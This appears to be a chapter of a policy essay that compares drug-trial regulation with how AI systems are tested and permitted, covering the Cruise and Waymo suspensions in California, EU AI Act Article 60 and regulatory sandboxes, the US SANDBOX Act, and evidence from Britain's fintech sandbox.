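The maker of a new medicine usually pays for the trials and picks the researchers, and it may earn billions if the results are good. American law allows this conflict of interest but is meant to limit its effects. The sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960. Since 1962, companies have had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in well-controlled trials that a drug works, in addition to showing that it is safe, before they can sell it.

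Before giving an experimental drug to anyone, a company must send the FDA its plan and wait 30 days, during which the agency can halt the trial. An ethics board must also approve the plan, and participants must normally consent. Early trials check safety in a few dozen people. Later trials compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment by randomly assigning hundreds or thousands of patients to one or the other.

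The company also has to name the main outcome in advance. Suppose a useless product has a 5 percent chance of looking good on any one measure. A seller that tries 20 independent measures has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one apparent success, and could then report only the best result.

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at 55 large heart-disease trials funded by the American government. Of the 30 published before 2000, when researchers began to register their main outcomes publicly, 17 found a significant benefit. Only two of the 25 later trials did. The drop is large enough to suggest that some earlier successes came from choosing the outcome after seeing the results, though better standard care may have made further gains harder to find.

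These rules reduce the effect of the seller's interest without removing it. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a review of earlier research, found that company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices were 27 percent more likely than others to report favorable results.

In the trial model, the ban on selling before approval keeps *s*, the probability that use continues after a bad result, close to zero. No hospital has built its routines around the drug yet, and the company has no sales to protect. Even a regulator as strong as the FDA finds it much harder to stop a drug once it has let the drug onto the market early. In 2011 the agency approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, on preliminary evidence and required a further trial. That trial found no benefit in 2019, but the manufacturer contested withdrawal, and the FDA did not take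 the drug off the market until April 2023, about four years later.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A pill contains the same substance ten years after its trial, but AI companies change their products constantly, so a trial result may describe a version that nobody uses any more. A regulator would have to decide which updates need a new trial, and a strict rule could delay safety fixes.

Medicines also mostly affect the patient, who can agree to the risk, whereas driverless cars and police cameras affect everyone nearby.

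Drug-style trials are hardest to apply to general-purpose models. A drug company seeks approval for a drug to treat a named condition, and researchers can count how many patients recover. A frontier model has no single purpose, and the harms that worry regulators most are too rare for a trial to measure. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has a certain side effect, the true rate could still be about one in 1,000.

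The comparison with drug trials works better for narrower systems, such as software that flags faces or ranks job applicants. The statistician David Spiegelhalter has proposed testing algorithms in phases, as drugs are tested: first for accuracy on stored data, then against human experts, then for whether they do more good than harm in practice. He found in 2020 that nearly all published evaluations of medical and policing algorithms had stopped at the first phase.

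### Driverless cars in California

California passed its law on driverless cars in 2012, when only a few experimental ones existed. Google, whose project later became Waymo, supported it. The law required the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to write rules for testing and for public use. A company needs one DMV permit to test with a safety driver, another to test without one, and a third to offer its cars to the public. To charge passengers, it also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission.

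By 2023, companies with testing permits had to report collisions to the DMV within ten days. They also had to report each year how often the software failed or the safety driver took over. This yearly count is a weak measure of safety, because a company can lower it by driving on easier roads. The rules did not set a maximum crash rate.

In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission let Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. The city had asked the commission to impose safety requirements first, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), but could not force it to do so.

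On the night of October 2, a human driver hit a woman on a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to seven miles an hour.

According to the California DMV's suspension order (2023), Cruise met DMV officials on October 3 and showed them video that ended at the first stop. The officials learned about the dragging from another government agency and asked for the rest of the footage, which they received on October 13. They suspended Cruise's permits on October 24, which was 22 days after the accident and 11 days after they got the full video.

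Cruise disputed this account and said it had shown the officials the full video, according to Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023). A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play the whole video but probably had a poor internet connection. The firm also found that they had not mentioned the dragging aloud. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false accident report with the national road safety regulator.

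The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives four legal grounds for the suspension, including that the company had misrepresented safety information. The seller's permit therefore depended on its honesty. This is a practical answer to the problem of relying on a seller's testimony, because the DMV could act on what it believed Cruise had concealed without first proving that the cars were more dangerous than human drivers.

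The DMV did not need a court order to suspend Cruise. Cruise could ask for a hearing within 60 days, but the suspension stayed in force in the meantime and would last until the company showed it had corrected the problem. The British government's proposals for facial recognition and Anthropic's leaked draft bill would both require officials to persuade a judge first.

The DMV stopped the riskiest use but let Cruise continue testing with safety drivers. This left a safer way to gather evidence, although opponents often say that a moratorium would end learning from real use. Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country two days after the DMV's decision. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

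The permits did not protect the woman, and the regulator could not see directly what the car had done. Cruise's cars kept carrying passengers for three weeks after the accident while officials worked out what had happened.

### The order against Waymo

The DMV acted much faster in November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. Three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to get around highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that these incidents happened in the same week as the order, which took effect on November 11. The DMV called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety".

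The order covers both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo therefore cannot return its driverless cars to the freeways, even for testing, until it has shown the DMV that it has fixed the problem.

The DMV restricted only the setting where the cars kept making the same dangerous mistake. Waymo could still use city streets, where they may be safer than human drivers. Its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which Fortune reported that month, found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. That figure comes from the seller, but if it is roughly right, taking every Waymo car off the road could have led to more injuries.

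The DMV had already tried a milder remedy. After Waymo's cars drove into construction zones on May 18, the DMV imposed restrictions, and the company made corrections and, in June, recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles. The cars drove into construction zones again in November. The DMV had misjudged the fix, which did not work, and put road workers at risk by allowing the cars back.

The DMV's authority also ends at the state border. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo paused its freeway rides in every city where it offered them. Outside California, this was the company's choice.

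### Article 60 and the European sandboxes

The EU's AI Act applies a similar permit system to trials of high-risk AI, such as hiring software. The Act generally exempts research and testing done before a product goes on sale, but this exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, according to the text collected by ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws. Edmonton's police argued that a proof of concept did not need prior approval, which would have been harder to defend in Europe.

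Article 60 of the EU AI Act requires the company to write a testing plan that sets out the trial's objectives, methods and duration, and the people involved. A national market surveillance authority must approve the plan. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules that out. A risky trial could therefore begin before an understaffed regulator has reviewed the plan.

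A test may last up to six months. The company can extend it for another six by notifying the authority and explaining why, without new approval. The authority can make unannounced inspections. The company must report any serious incident and reduce the danger at once. If it can't reduce the danger, it must suspend or end the test. The company is also liable for any damage the test causes.

Participants must give informed consent. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and have their data deleted. The company must tell them beforehand, among other things, the purpose of the test and any inconvenience it may cause (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*).

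Police tests can go ahead without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. In that case, neither the test nor its result may have "any negative effect on the subjects", and the police must delete the subjects' data afterward. Read literally, the ban on negative effects would rule out trials like London's, in which officers stopped people because of an alert. It could allow a trial in which nobody acts on the matches.

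The police exception still has two gaps. The Act defines a subject as someone who "participates" in the test, and a court might have to decide whether that includes a passer-by. Records of police tests also go into a part of the EU's database that the public cannot see, so outsiders would find it hard to check whether the police had followed the rule.

Article 60 does not require a pass mark or evidence that the product is useful. The Berlin trial, whose organizers refused to say what would count as failure, might have satisfied it. The European Commission is supposed to specify what a testing plan must contain, and it could require a measure of success.

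Companies can also test in a regulatory sandbox, where they agree on a plan with the authority, which supervises them and advises them on how to comply. If they follow the plan and the advice in good faith, the authority will not fine them for breaking the AI Act, though they remain liable for harm. The authority can suspend a test if its risks cannot be adequately reduced.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, gave member states until August 2, 2027 to have at least one national sandbox running, a year later than first planned. It also extended Article 60's testing rules to AI in products such as medical devices and toys, and let member states set up similar schemes for vehicles and aircraft. The extension has applied since August 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world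 testing*.

The postponed duties for selling high-risk systems will not apply to uses such as hiring until December 2, 2027, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). Until then, a company that tests hiring software on real applicants needs an approved plan and the applicants' consent, while one that only sells the software does not have to meet the high-risk duties. A product that is on the market before the deadline can stay there without meeting them unless its design changes significantly. So for more than a year, a seller can avoid the rules on trials by not running one, though data protection and discrimination law still apply.

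National sandboxes could also differ in strictness. In April, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) warned that companies might choose the least demanding one, and noted that the Commission had not yet adopted detailed common rules. In September, the Commission proposed a recommendation on sandboxes of all kinds, not only those for AI. It is not binding, but Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. According to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026), member states agreed on December 4 on common principles that allow sandboxes to include temporary exemptions from particular legal requirements.

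### American sandboxes that waive the rules

Such exemptions are the main purpose of the SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced in September 2025. A company could ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or change federal rules that hindered its AI product. A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it up to a total of ten years. The agency responsible for the rule would have a limited time to object, and its silence would count as agreement. If the agency refused, the White House office could overrule it.

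There is a reasonable case for waivers, because many rules were written for work done by people, and some of them may protect nobody when a machine does it. Under a waiver, a company would have to describe the risks and how it would reduce them, and report any harm. Repealing the rule would impose none of these conditions.

But the bill would reverse the order used for medicines. The FDA keeps a drug off the market until the company has shown that it works. A waiver would remove an existing protection while the company found out whether anyone needed it, and customers might never know they had lost it.

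A Texas law in force since January 2026 lets companies test AI systems for up to 36 months without the state enforcing the laws it has waived.

### Who gains from a sandbox

The best evidence comes from finance. In 2016 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first regulatory sandbox, which let new financial firms try products on a limited number of real customers. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) studied how it affected firms' funding in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks.

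Firms entered the sandbox in groups at different times, so the researchers compared firms that had already entered with firms that would enter later. The regulator had selected both. A comparison with all other firms would have been misleading, because the regulator chose promising applicants who might have attracted investors anyway. The researchers also compared participants with similar firms that never entered.

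Firms raised about 15 percent more capital after entering the sandbox, and their chance of raising any rose by half. Smaller and younger firms gained most. The researchers think that investors took the regulator's acceptance as a sign of quality, and that the sandbox made complying with the rules cheaper and less uncertain.

Under a binding stop rule, a seller loses the sales it would have made after a bad result, but a license to test can attract investment before there is any result. The trial model left out this reason for a seller to accept supervision. The license also creates a risk for the public, because investors and customers may mistake permission to test a product for evidence that it works.

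There is much less evidence about how customers fared. In a 2017 review of its first two groups of firms, the Financial Conduct Authority reported that it had accepted 50 of 146 applicants and that 41 of those had gone on to test. About 90 percent of the firms that finished testing in the first group were moving toward a wider launch. The regulator had made firms agree safeguards for customers, but it did not measure whether those customers ended up better off than people who used other products. The high launch rate could mean either that the firms were good or that the tests were easy to pass.

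### The four questions, side by side

California's permits for driverless cars and London's facial recognition trials both let an organization test a technology on people who had not volunteered. The table applies the four questions to Cruise's driverless testing and the London police trials.

| | Cruise in San Francisco (licensed) | Facial recognition in London, 2016–2019 (unlicensed) |
|---|---|---|
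| Who designed and judged the trial, and by what measure? | Cruise designed it and reported to the DMV, with no required safety score | The police designed it and outside researchers judged it, with no clear measure of usefulness |
| Was there a stop rule? | Yes, an unreasonable risk to the public, though without a number | None on record |
| Who could enforce it? | The DMV, at once and without a court | No regulator with clear authority |
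| Did a binding rule follow, and when? | The law came first, in 2012 | No new law by December 2026, only proposals |

The licensed trial does better on three of the four questions, but a license alone did not produce good evidence. California asked Cruise for reports without saying how safe its cars had to be, and it learned the most important fact about the accident from someone other than Cruise. London did better on the first question because its police let in independent observers, though the observers could not end the trials.
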